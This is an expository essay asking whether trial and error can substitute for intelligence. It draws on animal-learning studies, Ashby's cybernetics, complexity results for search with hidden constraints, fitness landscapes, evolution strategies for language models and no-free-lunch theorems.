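# Can trial and error substitute for intelligence? How feedback-driven search works and how it fails

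## What trial and error is, and what it would have to replace

Trial and error means solving a problem by making varied attempts and using the result of each to shape the next. The phrase was in print by 1833, in the title of a handbook on finding latitude at sea. Animals learn by trial and error, cooks and engineers rely on it, and many computer programs use it. Biologists describe natural selection in similar terms. Because the method requires so little knowledge at the start, people have long asked whether enough attempts, corrected by their results, can make up for a limited ability to reason.

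### Morgan's dog and Thorndike's cats

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out of the front garden by lifting the latch of the iron gate with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan granted in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that an onlooker might well suppose the dog saw clearly what he wanted and how to get it.

Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate for three or four minutes, putting his head between the bars in different places to look at the road and paying no special attention to the gate. Then he happened to put his head under the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and was starting to look out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and ran out. On every outing after that, Morgan waited for Tony to lift the latch. Tony needed about a dozen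 outings, over nearly three weeks, to learn to go straight to the right gap. The habit lasted the rest of his life, as Morgan recalled in *The Animal Mind*, though he never learned, even when offered biscuits, to use his muzzle instead of the back of his head. Morgan concluded that a single observation, however careful, cannot explain how an animal came to behave as it does.

His reading of Tony rests partly on the rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, that we should not explain an animal's act by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The rule is a policy for choosing between explanations, so it cannot prove that Tony had no idea what a latch does. The record of attempts is stronger evidence, because a dog that understood the latch would hardly have needed a dozen outings.

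The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) studied the question in the laboratory, using the puzzle boxes described in *Animal intelligence*. He shut hungry cats in small wooden cages with food in sight outside. A simple act opened the door, such as pulling a loop of cord, pressing a lever or standing on a platform. The cat clawed about until it happened to do the right thing, and over many trials, in Thorndike's phrase, pleasure "stamped in" the successful impulse while the others faded. Morgan's summary of the experiments includes a variant in which the door opened when the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned to do this even though they could not have worked out from the box that licking would open the door, and the lick tended to shrink until only a vestige remained.

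### The loop in five steps

A home baker's bread comes out too dense, and the baker has little idea why. The baker first proposes a change, such as more water, a longer rise or a hotter oven. Each change the baker could try is a candidate, and a trial is one attempt with one candidate, followed by a result. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the candidates tried is good. If the baker changes only the oven settings but the problem is the yeast, coverage is zero, and careful tasting will not help.

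The test is the procedure for deciding which candidates to accept. The baker cuts the loaf and tastes it. Feedback is what the baker learns from the trial, which may be as little as "still bad" or as detailed as "well risen, but burnt underneath". A false positive is a bad candidate that passes the test, such as a poor loaf that hungry guests praise. If the baker starts measuring the loaf's height because it is easier to judge than taste, height becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal.

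The third step is credit assignment, working out which earlier choice caused the result. If the baker added water and let the dough rise longer in an unusually warm kitchen, a better loaf has at least three possible causes. Tony faced a similar difficulty. Morgan thought the dog was slow to learn partly because gazing out into the road had so little connection with getting out into it.

Then the baker has to retain what worked so that later trials can build on it. A note in the margin of the recipe is enough. One of Morgan's students told him of a staghound that opened a yard door by scratching all over it until a paw struck the latch. Three years later the dog still scratched all over the door and opened it no more easily than before, because it hadn't retained where to strike despite many successes. Retention can also trap a searcher at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change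 improves although better ones exist further away. The baker's recipe may be the best of its kind even though a quite different way of making dough would give better bread.

Finally, the searcher has to be able to try again after a failure. Each loaf uses up flour, money and the patience of the people who eat it, and a kitchen fire ends the search, whatever the baker might have learned from it. Tony lost a few seconds when he tried a wrong gap in the railings. His success at the gate depended on his mistakes being that minor as much as on anything he remembered.

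### Intelligence as prediction

A professional baker might look at the same dense loaf, decide that the dough had too little time to rise, and fix the problem on the next attempt. For comparison with trial and error, intelligence here means this ability to predict, without trying them, which candidates will work. This is a working definition, as Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence.

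The definition has the advantage of allowing for degrees. Morgan's contemporary L. T. Hobhouse imagined a horse that learns to lift a latch and a man who explains to a child how the latch comes out of its catch. A physicist might object that the man knows nothing about the latch unless he understands the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician might find fault with the physicist. Hobhouse concluded that any line between reasoning and lesser kinds of knowing is arbitrary. Morgan replied that the line is real because animals do not analyse their situation at all. The definition by prediction doesn't settle this dispute, because it concerns only how well each one in Hobhouse's example would do with an unfamiliar latch.

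A searcher predicts well when it has a good world model, a representation of what will follow from an action. The professional baker knows that yeast gives off gas and that dough has to hold it. Tony the dog lacked such a model when he played with a ball. Morgan threw the ball into a corner so that it bounced off to the left, and within four days Tony had learned to cut across and meet it. On the fifth day Morgan made it bounce to the right, but Tony ran left and took eleven minutes to find it. He later learned the short cut to the right, and then failed when the ball went left again. He never learned to predict the bounce from the direction of the throw.

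*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures intelligence by the number of failures before the first correct answer, treated as a random variable. The smaller its mean and variance, the more intelligent the subject. At the lowest of the paper's three levels, the subject does no better than blind enumeration. This is a natural measure, but it combines foresight with skill in using feedback. A beginning baker who guesses badly but learns a lot from each failed loaf could score as well as one who guesses well and learns nothing. We need to measure the two abilities separately to ask whether one can substitute for the other.

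In practice, trial and error and knowledge nearly always occur together. Simon (1962) wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* that human problem solving consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity", where the selectivity comes from rules of thumb that suggest what to try first. Knowledge removes most of the candidates before any trial takes place, and trials decide among the rest. Even a beginning baker, for example, knows not to add sand. A baker's rules of thumb come from many earlier loaves, most of them baked by other people. More generally, according to Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation*, the expectations that guide a practical problem solver came from earlier rounds of success and failure.

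### Three claims about substitution

Someone who says that trial and error can substitute for intelligence may mean any of three things. The weakest is that it can reach the same result, given enough time and resources. Cziko, in *Without Miracles*, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who tries every four-digit code. A thief who tries all 10,000 will find the one the owner already knows. The claim holds whenever a good candidate is on the list, the test identifies it and the searcher can continue long enough to reach it. The thief may not meet the last condition, because the owner may cancel the card first.

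A stronger claim is that trial and error is practical. Its total burden is roughly the number of trials multiplied by the time and materials each one takes, plus any harm the failures do. If a recipe has ten quantities and the baker considers ten settings for each, there are ten billion possible recipes. Trying them all at one loaf a day would take more than 27 million years. The weak claim is true for this baker but useless. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on the time and materials each loaf takes, how many other recipes each result rules out, and how much the baker knew to begin with.

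The strongest version of the claim is that trial and error can solve every kind of problem in a practical amount of time and number of trials. No number of successes can establish this, because the problems solved may share features that other problems lack. One such feature is quick feedback: a baker who changes a recipe learns the result within hours, while someone who changes their diet to live to ninety learns the result only once, too late to use it.

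Arguments often slip from one claim to another, usually by citing natural selection. In a parable by Zhan and colleagues, members of a species queue outside a room. Each goes in and answers a question. A wrong answer makes the individual vanish, but the species passes once one member answers correctly. Evolution is good evidence that blind search can solve very hard problems if enough attempts can fail. In the parable, the species survives those failures because each one eliminates only an individual, but a searcher with only one life or one budget cannot search this way.

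### Blind variation and selective retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its general form in 1960, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". Karl Popper called much the same thing "trial and error-elimination", and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called it "generate and test", according to Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method*. The idea does not depend on Darwin. Alexander Bain published a version of it in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*, and Campbell's paper did not cite Darwin, according to Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022).

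*The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* (Jung, Mead and colleagues, 2013) quotes three conditions that Campbell named: something must introduce variation, a consistent process must select among the variants, and something must preserve and reproduce those selected. Campbell does not list credit assignment and survival as separate conditions. A lone baker has to attend to both, but biological evolution hardly needs them listed separately, because whole organisms reproduce without anyone knowing which trait helped, and a population can outlast the death of most of its members.

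The word "blind" has caused most of the trouble, because it is mistaken for "random." A baker who adds ten more grams of water at every attempt follows a strict order, but is still blind if nothing indicates which amount will work. Simonton, for decades the theory's most active defender among psychologists, concedes that his earlier work wrongly equated blindness with randomness. He now defines blindness by a single quantity, v, a person's prior knowledge of how useful a candidate will prove. It runs from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise, and a candidate is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. Blindness in this sense is the opposite of intelligence as prediction. When James Watson used models to fit the bases of DNA together, he knew that one of four combinations had to work, so v was about ¼ for each.

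*Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) separates meanings of "blind" that Campbell did not keep distinct. Biologists call variation undirected when a variant's usefulness does not affect how likely it is to arise. Some mutations are far more common than others, but not because they would help. By that standard, much human thinking is not blind, since a baker with dense bread thinks of yeast and water because they seem likely to matter. Campbell later proposed the weaker word "unjustified", meaning that the person does not know in advance whether the idea is any good. Nearly every new idea is blind in that sense, including a professional's confident diagnosis. Kronfeldner concludes that much of the long debate concerned a claim that few would dispute. The weaker sense also does not help answer whether trial and error can substitute for intelligence, because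 it puts the expert and the beginner in the same class, so Simonton's sliding scale is more useful here.

Campbell accepted that real searches have guidance, but he disagreed with Simon about what the guidance explains. The Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that Simon worked on, kept any step that made a formula more similar to its target and discarded the rest. Campbell called such selectivity "already achieved wisdom" and a partial truth, in passages quoted in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail* (2020). It shortens the search, but it also rules out roundabout solutions that begin by moving away from the target. He argued that anything new has to come from blind generation among the remaining alternatives. He used the term "vicarious selector" for stored knowledge that screens an idea before it is tried in the world, as Principia Cybernetica explains.

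*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this plan, in which language models propose methods for scientific problems. Each model sees only part of the problem description, so that they don't all propose the familiar approach. Another model, trained on earlier proposals and their measured outcomes, ranks the new ones, and the system discards the lower half before any resource-intensive test. The ranking model is a vicarious selector in Campbell's sense, because it predicts how well a proposal will do before it is tried. The design therefore contains a fair amount of intelligence, even though it is named after blind variation.

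Campbell also made a much larger claim, that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko, who is sympathetic, looks for exceptions. A blank key pushed into a lock comes out with marks that show where to file, and a computer gains a new ability when someone copies a program onto it. Cziko grants that Campbell goes too far if he means that every such mechanism works by selection today. He defends the broader claim by arguing that copying transmits knowledge without creating any, and that a mechanism able to produce a fit directly must itself have come from earlier selection. On this account the trials took place earlier, during evolution or centuries of craft, so it doesn't help a baker choose between buying a textbook and baking another forty loaves.

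## How feedback sets the number of trials needed

A baker who hears only "good" or "bad" after each loaf will usually need more loaves to get the bread right than one who hears what was wrong. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how large such a difference can be. He wanted to explain how a brain comes to behave well without a designer, and he experimented with a machine, the homeostat, whose four units kept changing their connections until the whole machine settled into a stable state. The human brain has billions of cells, and Ashby concluded that if people learned as the homeostat did, by waiting for one lucky arrangement to supply every adult skill at once, they would wait forever.

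### A thousand switches

His illustration has a thousand variables, each with an even chance of settling in any second. We can picture the variables as a thousand on/off switches, each with one right position. A searcher makes one test a second without knowing which positions are right.

Suppose a single lamp lights up only when all 1,000 switches are right. A searcher who tries one random combination per second needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds on average, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Keeping a list of failed combinations would prevent repeats but only halve the average wait.

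If each switch has its own lamp, the searcher can settle the switches one at a time. Ashby estimated that this would take about eight minutes, or 500 seconds, which is right if half the switches are already in position and each of the others takes a second to turn. A searcher who spends a second checking every switch needs 1,000 seconds. Ashby's formula, which divides the number of variables by the chance of success per second, gives 2,000 seconds. That is the average time for someone who sets each switch by tossing a coin every second until its lamp lights. The differences between these times are negligible compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

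If the searcher can see all thousand lamps at once, a single test shows which switches to turn, and the job takes about a second. Even someone who reset each unlit switch by coin toss would finish in about eleven seconds.

The searcher is equally ignorant in every case, but the feedback determines what the searcher can keep from one trial to the next. Separate lamps show which switches to leave alone, while a single dark lamp gives no reason to keep any of them as they are. The thief with the stolen bank card may likewise have to try all 10,000 codes, because the machine accepts or rejects each code as a whole. If it marked the correct digits, the thief could try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, and would enter the right code by the tenth attempt at the latest.

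Ashby also gave the example of someone watching traffic for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars have to show the digits in order, the wait averages ten billion cars. Ashby estimated that it falls to about fifty if other cars may come in between. The true average is 100, because each digit takes an average of ten cars to appear.

A meter that shows only how many switches are right gives much less information than a lamp for every switch, but it would still be enough. The searcher could turn one switch at a time and see whether the count rose or fell, which would take about a thousand tests. This works because the right position of each switch doesn't depend on the others. When parts affect one another, a searcher who follows a rising score may end up at a local optimum.

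### Counting in bits

Information theory lets us compare these kinds of feedback in bits. A bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) points out that each well-designed question in the game Twenty Questions reveals one bit, so twenty answers can single out one thing among about a million (2²⁰). A yes/no answer cannot give more than one bit on average. Specifying the right setting of a thousand switches takes 1,000 bits, so a searcher who gets one yes/no answer a second needs at least 1,000 seconds on average. Ashby's 500 seconds must therefore leave out some of the checking. When all the lamps are visible, each test gives a thousand yes/no answers, so one test is enough.

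An answer gives a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = ½, this equals 1. For the thief's first guess, with p = 1/10,000, it is about 0.0015. For the single lamp, it is about 10⁻²⁹⁸, because the answer is almost certain to be no, and each no rules out only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

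Trial and error tends to have this problem. A player of Twenty Questions can begin by asking whether the thing is alive, which splits the possibilities into two large groups. But a trial usually tests one complete candidate, and when good candidates are rare, the result is nearly always a predictable failure.

Ashby's later book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) compares the two ways of searching using the example of finding one particular atom in the visible universe, which the book takes to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Examining the atoms one by one, at a million a second, could take some 3 × 10⁵⁷ centuries. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes.

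Halving is useful only if the searcher has a practical way to test candidates in groups, and no instrument can test half the universe. The book's more practical example is a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, which makes about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, and the searcher can check each part alone, 1,250 tests are enough, 25 for each input. Ashby thought that most systems on Earth can be divided into separate parts like this, and that we take it for granted. In a world where everything affected everything else, turning a page might change the lights and make the table move.

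### Failures that come with a label

Most failures in ordinary life reveal more than that the attempt failed, but less than whether each part of it was right. *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) models this kind of feedback mathematically. In the model, a good candidate must satisfy a list of rules that the searcher cannot see. After each failed trial, the searcher learns the label of one rule the candidate broke, but not what the rule requires. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial may learn that a compound causes headaches without learning which component is responsible. If a candidate breaks several rules, the searcher learns of only one, which may be the least useful.

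Say a baker has four yes/no choices, which allow sixteen possible loaves: extra water, a long rise, a hot oven and milk. The baker doesn't know that the bread is dense without a long rise, pale unless the oven is hot or the dough contains milk, and sticky with extra water. A taster names one fault in every bad loaf. The baker knows only that each fault has one or more cures, any one of which is enough, and that each cure is to include or leave out one of the four things.

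The first loaf has none of the four. It is dense and pale, but the taster mentions only the density. Leaving everything out did not cure the density, so the cure must be to include something. The second loaf has extra water, a hot oven and milk, but no long rise. It comes out dense and sticky, and the taster again mentions only the density. That leaves the long rise as the only possible cure. After two loaves, the baker can rule out all eight possible loaves that lack a long rise, including six the baker has not baked.

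The third loaf has only the long rise, and the taster calls it pale. The fix must be water, heat or milk. The baker guesses heat, and the fourth loaf is good. If the taster had said only "bad" each time, an unlucky baker could have needed fourteen loaves. The baker still doesn't know that extra water makes the bread sticky, or that milk would also have fixed the paleness.

### How many failures are enough

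The same bookkeeping works for any number of choices. In the general problem, which computer scientists call satisfiability, the searcher must find yes/no values for n variables that satisfy m clauses. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its conditions holds. For every clause, the searcher keeps a list of the conditions it might contain, starting with all 2n possible conditions, and proposes only candidates that meet at least one condition on every list. Each failure lets the searcher cross at least one condition off the broken clause's list, so there can be at most 2mn failures. With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the limit is 200,000, while the number of possible candidates is about 10³⁰.

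The search takes "order mn" trials, meaning mn multiplied by some constant. Bei and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the number of clauses is at least of order n². For fewer clauses, they proved only that any method needs at least order m^(3/2) trials.

Discovering the rules can take far longer than finding a candidate that satisfies them. Suppose there is either no rule or a single rule that forbids one candidate. Almost any candidate will work, but a searcher who wants to know which rule, if any, applies may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ candidates.

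Stable matching is the problem of pairing two equal groups, such as medical graduates and hospital posts, so that no graduate and hospital both prefer each other to the partners they have. If the preferences are hidden, a trial is a complete set of pairings, and each failure reveals one graduate and one hospital that prefer each other to their assigned partners. With n on each side, the search takes between order n² and order n² log n trials. For 100 graduates, no method can guarantee success in fewer than 4,950 trials, but that is a tiny fraction of the about 10¹⁵⁸ possible sets of pairings.

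The method behind the upper figure treats each participant's preferences as a hidden ranking. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. The searcher proposes a complete ranking and learns of one pair that is the wrong way round. If the searcher orders the items by their average position in all the rankings still possible, each failure leaves fewer than 8/11 of those rankings, whichever pair is reported. Fewer than fifty failures are therefore enough to identify the hidden ranking. The skill lies in choosing a trial that will be informative however it fails, which is as close as this kind of search gets to halving the possibilities with each question in Twenty Questions.

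Subset sum doesn't allow this. The task is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. According to Bei and colleagues, a searcher who cannot see the input needs on the order of 2ⁿ trials for n numbers, which is no real improvement on trying every selection. The total depends on all the chosen numbers together, so the searcher cannot settle one before moving on to the next. The same is true of Ashby's switches with the single lamp.

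### When choosing the next trial is the hard part

These counts leave out the work of deciding what to try. Bei and colleagues wanted to isolate the difficulty caused by hidden rules, so they let the searcher freely use a solver for the same problem with the rules visible. The satisfiability result depends on that solver, because clauses can be very hard to satisfy even when they are visible.

Their result on groups shows how much the work of choosing can matter. A group is a set of elements with a multiplication table that obeys certain laws. A simple example is a clock with a prime number of hours, where "multiplying" two hours means adding them and restarting from zero after a full turn. On a seven-hour clock, 5 and 4 make 2. Two groups are isomorphic, or the same in structure, if renaming the elements of one turns its table into the other's.

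Suppose someone has replaced the hours of such a clock with arbitrary names and hidden the table. The searcher has to work out which name stands for which hour. Each trial assigns an hour to every name, and each failure reveals one pair of names whose product is wrong. The problem would be easy if the searcher could see the table, because they could take any element other than zero, keep adding it to itself, and number the results in order.

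With the table hidden, the number of trials is still manageable. Each failure permanently rules out a possibility, and on the order of n⁶ trials are enough for a group of n elements. The corresponding problem for graphs, which are networks of points and lines, takes on the order of n² trials. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its proofs give them as here.) For a network of 20 points, the search fails at most 379 times, although there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to match its points with those of another network.

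Every new trial has to avoid all the possibilities already excluded, and finding one that does may take an impractical amount of computing. Bei and colleagues proved that no efficient method can solve the hidden clock problem unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists expect that they are not.

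The proof turns any efficient method for the hidden clock into an efficient way to solve a well-known hard problem, finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. The names stand for towns, and the hidden clock follows their order along some unknown round trip. Each trial proposes an order of the towns. If two neighbours in that order have no road between them, the order is wrong, and the tester can truthfully report a failure there. If all neighbours have roads between them, the proposed order is itself a round trip. The tester therefore never needs to know the trip in advance.

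The searcher in this model has no foresight and depends entirely on its skill in using feedback. That skill helps a great deal with satisfiability and stable matching. With the hidden clock, using the feedback well may be infeasible, even though the feedback is accurate and the number of trials is manageable. Extra trials therefore cannot always make up for a searcher's limited ability to work out what earlier failures imply.

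### What else a failure can reveal

*On the complexity of trial and error for constraint satisfaction problems* (Ivanyos, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2014) examines how the difficulty changes when a failure reveals more than a label. It begins with a puzzle much like Ashby's, in which each hidden rule requires one switch to be in one position. If a failure reveals the broken rule's label and its switch, the search is easy, because the searcher can turn that switch. If it reveals the label and the required position but not the switch, the hidden problem becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. With only a label, the problem is also NP-hard in general, but it is easy if no two rules are the same, as with Ashby's thousand switches. So in this puzzle, knowing which switch is wrong helps more than knowing which position a switch should be in.

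Ivanyos and colleagues also found a general way to translate hidden problems into visible ones. For each kind of feedback, a hidden problem is about as hard as a particular visible problem with more complicated rules. If each failure reveals the entire broken rule, the hidden problem is no harder than its visible version, up to a factor that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. They used the translation to give a simpler proof of the result about hidden groups.

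*Solving Linear Programming with Constraints Unknown* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2013) studies searches over quantities rather than yes/no choices. One example is a mobile phone network in which each transmitter has to be strong enough for its own receiver without drowning out the others. The operator may not know how strongly the signals interfere, but can try a setting and see which receivers have trouble. If every failed trial reveals all the violated limits, the problem is easy. If it reveals only the most severe violation, an efficient method still exists under a mild technical condition. If it reveals only one violation, which could be any of them, the search can take at least order m^(n/2) trials for m limits and an even number n of quantities. With 100 limits and 20 quantities, that is on the order of 10²⁰ trials.

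Bei and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to the possibility that no setting satisfies all the limits. They compare this problem with the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium, and similar feedback is enough to find one in a manageable number of trials.

The figure of 10²⁰ is a worst case, in which the limits and the reports are as unhelpful as possible, so the theorem doesn't imply that a typical network is that hard to tune. People who complain usually mention what bothers them most, and a searcher who can rely on that is much better off than in the worst case. In the theorems, every failure also counts the same, whether it spoils a loaf or harms a patient.

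A more serious limitation is the model's assumption that feedback is always accurate. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a method that works by elimination cannot recover a possibility it has wrongly crossed off. If the taster had mistakenly called the baker's third loaf dense, the baker would have crossed off the long rise, the last cure on the list, and concluded that good bread was impossible.

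## Where the candidates come from

The baker with four yes/no choices could try all sixteen possible loaves. Most real problems have too many candidates for that, so the searcher needs a rule for what to try next. The simplest rule is to make one small change to the best candidate so far and keep the change if it helps.

### Climbing by small changes

Computer scientists call this hill climbing. Suppose a recipe has ten yes/no choices, which makes 1,024 possible loaves. Each loaf has ten neighbours, which differ from it in a single choice. The baker bakes and scores one loaf, then does the same with its ten neighbours. If any of them scores higher, the baker adopts the best one and tries its neighbours next. Alternatively, the baker can adopt the first improvement and skip the remaining neighbours. Either way, the climb ends when no neighbour is better.

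The final loaf is a local optimum. The baker knows that it is better than its ten neighbours, but knows nothing about most of the other 1,013 loaves. Whether this matters depends on how much the effect of one choice changes with the others.

### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s the American biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the NK model, in which this dependence can be adjusted. N is the number of parts, each of which has two possible states, and K is the number of other parts that influence each part's contribution to the score. The model draws these contributions at random. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) describes a version in which they lie between 0 and 1 and a candidate's score is their average. Biologists picture the scores as heights in a landscape, with the local optima as its peaks.

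Suppose a recipe has three possible changes, so N = 3: extra water, a longer rise and a hotter oven. If K = 1, the contribution of each change also depends on one other change. The water's contribution depends on the rise, the rise's contribution depends on the oven, and the oven's contribution depends on the water. The numbers below are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Contribution of | Neither of the two changed | Only one changed | Both changed |
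|---|---|---|---|
| Water (depends on rise) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Rise (depends on oven) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Oven (depends on water) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The original recipe scores (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5. Extra water alone lowers the score to (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.3, and either of the other changes alone also gives 0.3. Any two changes together give 0.4, still below the original, but all three give 0.8. A hill climber who starts from the original recipe and tries one change at a time bakes three worse loaves and stops, without ever trying all three changes together.

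Testing every neighbour can even do harm here. A baker who starts with extra water alone, at 0.3, and tests them all will go back to the original recipe, because that is the biggest improvement. A baker who accepts the first improvement might try the longer rise first and move to 0.4, where the only further improvement leads to 0.8.

If K = 0, none of this can happen, because each part's better state doesn't depend on the states of the others. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and every climb reaches it. Ashby's thousand switches, with a meter showing how many are in the right position, form a landscape of this kind.

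At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every part influences every other. One change redraws all the contributions, and a candidate's score reveals nothing about its neighbours' scores. We can then count the peaks. A candidate and its N neighbours have N + 1 unrelated scores, and each of these is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a given candidate is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ candidates, so the expected number of peaks is

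2ᴺ/(N + 1).

For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93. For N = 20 it is nearly 50,000.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use this formula to settle an old disagreement between two founders of evolutionary theory. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, thought they had so many local peaks that a population would struggle to reach the highest. Ronald Fisher thought peaks must be rare when there are many dimensions, because a peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every one. Both are right about random landscapes, because as N grows, the share of candidates that are peaks shrinks towards zero while the number of peaks grows rapidly.

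Most of these peaks are poor. *Models of Extinction* explains that the typical peak gets lower as N grows, because the average of many random contributions is usually close to the middle of the range. The climbs are also short, since their length grows only with the logarithm of N.

Pahujani and Krug also calculate how likely small improvements are to lead from one candidate to a better one in a random landscape. Suppose the two differ in l parts, and a share β of all candidates score between them. The searcher can make the l changes in l! different orders. An order works if the score rises at every step. For that, all l − 1 candidates along the way must score between the two, which has probability βˡ⁻¹. Given that they do, the probability that their scores are in rising order is 1/(l − 1)!. The expected number of working orders is therefore lβˡ⁻¹. With ten differences and β = ½, that is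 about 0.02, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders. The odds improve considerably if the searcher can also make a change and later undo it.

Real landscapes lie between the extremes, and biologists have only recently begun to measure them. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* that found the landscape very rugged but its peaks easy to reach. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) reports 514 local peaks, only 74 of them high, in what appears to be the same experiment.

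Another study examined the fifteen mutations that separate the original spike protein of the COVID-19 virus from that of the Omicron variant. Those mutations could be added one at a time in 1.3 trillion orders, and none of them makes the protein bind more tightly to human cells at every step. The researchers concluded that binding was the wrong score, because Omicron spread by evading the immune system. A search that seems to have passed through worse candidates may have been improving at every step on a different score.

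### Why many dimensions slow a random search

When a recipe consists of quantities instead of yes/no choices, each quantity adds a dimension to the search. With many dimensions, a searcher who doesn't know which direction leads uphill climbs slowly, even on a smooth slope without local optima.

When a searcher adjusts n quantities by taking a small step of fixed length in a random direction, the step's length is spread over n dimensions, so the part that points uphill is typically only about 1/√n of it. Half of these steps go downhill, and the searcher rejects them. Averaged over all trials, including the rejected ones, the gain is 1/√(2πn), or about 0.4/√n, of what a step of the same length straight uphill would gain. Matching the height gained by one such uphill step therefore takes about 25 random trials with 100 quantities and about 2,500 with a million. The constant 1/√(2π) also appears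 in the limit on expected progress in *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022).

The penalty is larger on a curved hill. Almost all of a random step goes sideways, which loses height on a curved hill, so the steps have to be shorter by a further factor of about √n. This fits the result in *Distributed Evolution Strategies for Black-box Stochastic Optimization* (2022) that such a search is about n times slower than gradient descent, which calculates the steepest direction from a formula. Knowing that direction before taking a step is a form of prediction. A searcher without a formula could find it by varying each of the n quantities separately, but this takes about n trials, which cancels the speedup.

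The searcher also has to adjust the length of the steps. Steps that are too long overshoot the peak, and steps that are too short make little progress. A traditional rule, from the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, is to lengthen the steps when more than one in five succeeds and shorten them when fewer do. Without such an adjustment, according to *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017), the search can be as slow as picking candidates completely at random.

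Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used random changes to improve language models, although by this arithmetic the method should be hopeless for models with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each round they made thirty copies of a model, added random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the copies on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then shifted the original model towards the noise in the copies that had scored well. A model with three billion parameters went from solving 10.0% of the puzzles to 60.5%. The best result with reinforcement learning, the usual method of training on rewards, was 32.5%. Earlier searches of this kind had used 10,000 copies or more on far smaller networks.

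One explanation, from Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026), is that good candidates are dense around a large model that has already learned from a great deal of text. For some tasks, most random changes to the model's parameters improved accuracy. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested the idea on 18 models. For each model, the researchers made 300 random changes, kept the 20 that did best on one set of school mathematics questions, and tested those on a fresh set. In 12 of the 18 models, some of the selected changes still helped. On average, though, only a fifth of the 20 did, so most were false positives.

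The formula for the smooth slope is still correct. It compares a random step with the best possible step, and on a steep enough slope, a tiny fraction of the best step is a real improvement. But these searches succeeded largely because of their starting point, which earlier training had produced using enormous amounts of data and computing.

### No free lunch

Hill climbing suits some landscapes better than others, which raises the question of whether some cleverer rule would suit them all. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that none can. Let f stand for a problem, meaning an assignment of a score to every candidate, and let m be the number of different candidates tried. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of scores,

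Σ P(scores | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(scores | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible problems f. Averaged over all problems, every method does equally well, including random search.

A case with three loaves shows why. Each loaf is either good or bad, so there are eight possible problems. The first loaf the baker tries is good in four of them. In those four, each of the other two loaves is good twice and bad twice, so the first result doesn't help the baker choose the next loaf. The same holds for any number of loaves and scores. On average over all problems, a hill climber is therefore no better at finding high scores than a searcher who always moves towards lower ones.

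The standard reply is that nobody faces all possible problems equally often. In nearly all of them the scores follow no pattern, whereas adding a gram of salt to a real loaf barely changes its taste. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a tie in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets meet this condition, and sets of practical problems probably don't, because after a shuffle similar loaves would no longer have similar scores. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real learning problems share much structure and that neural networks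 are well suited to it.

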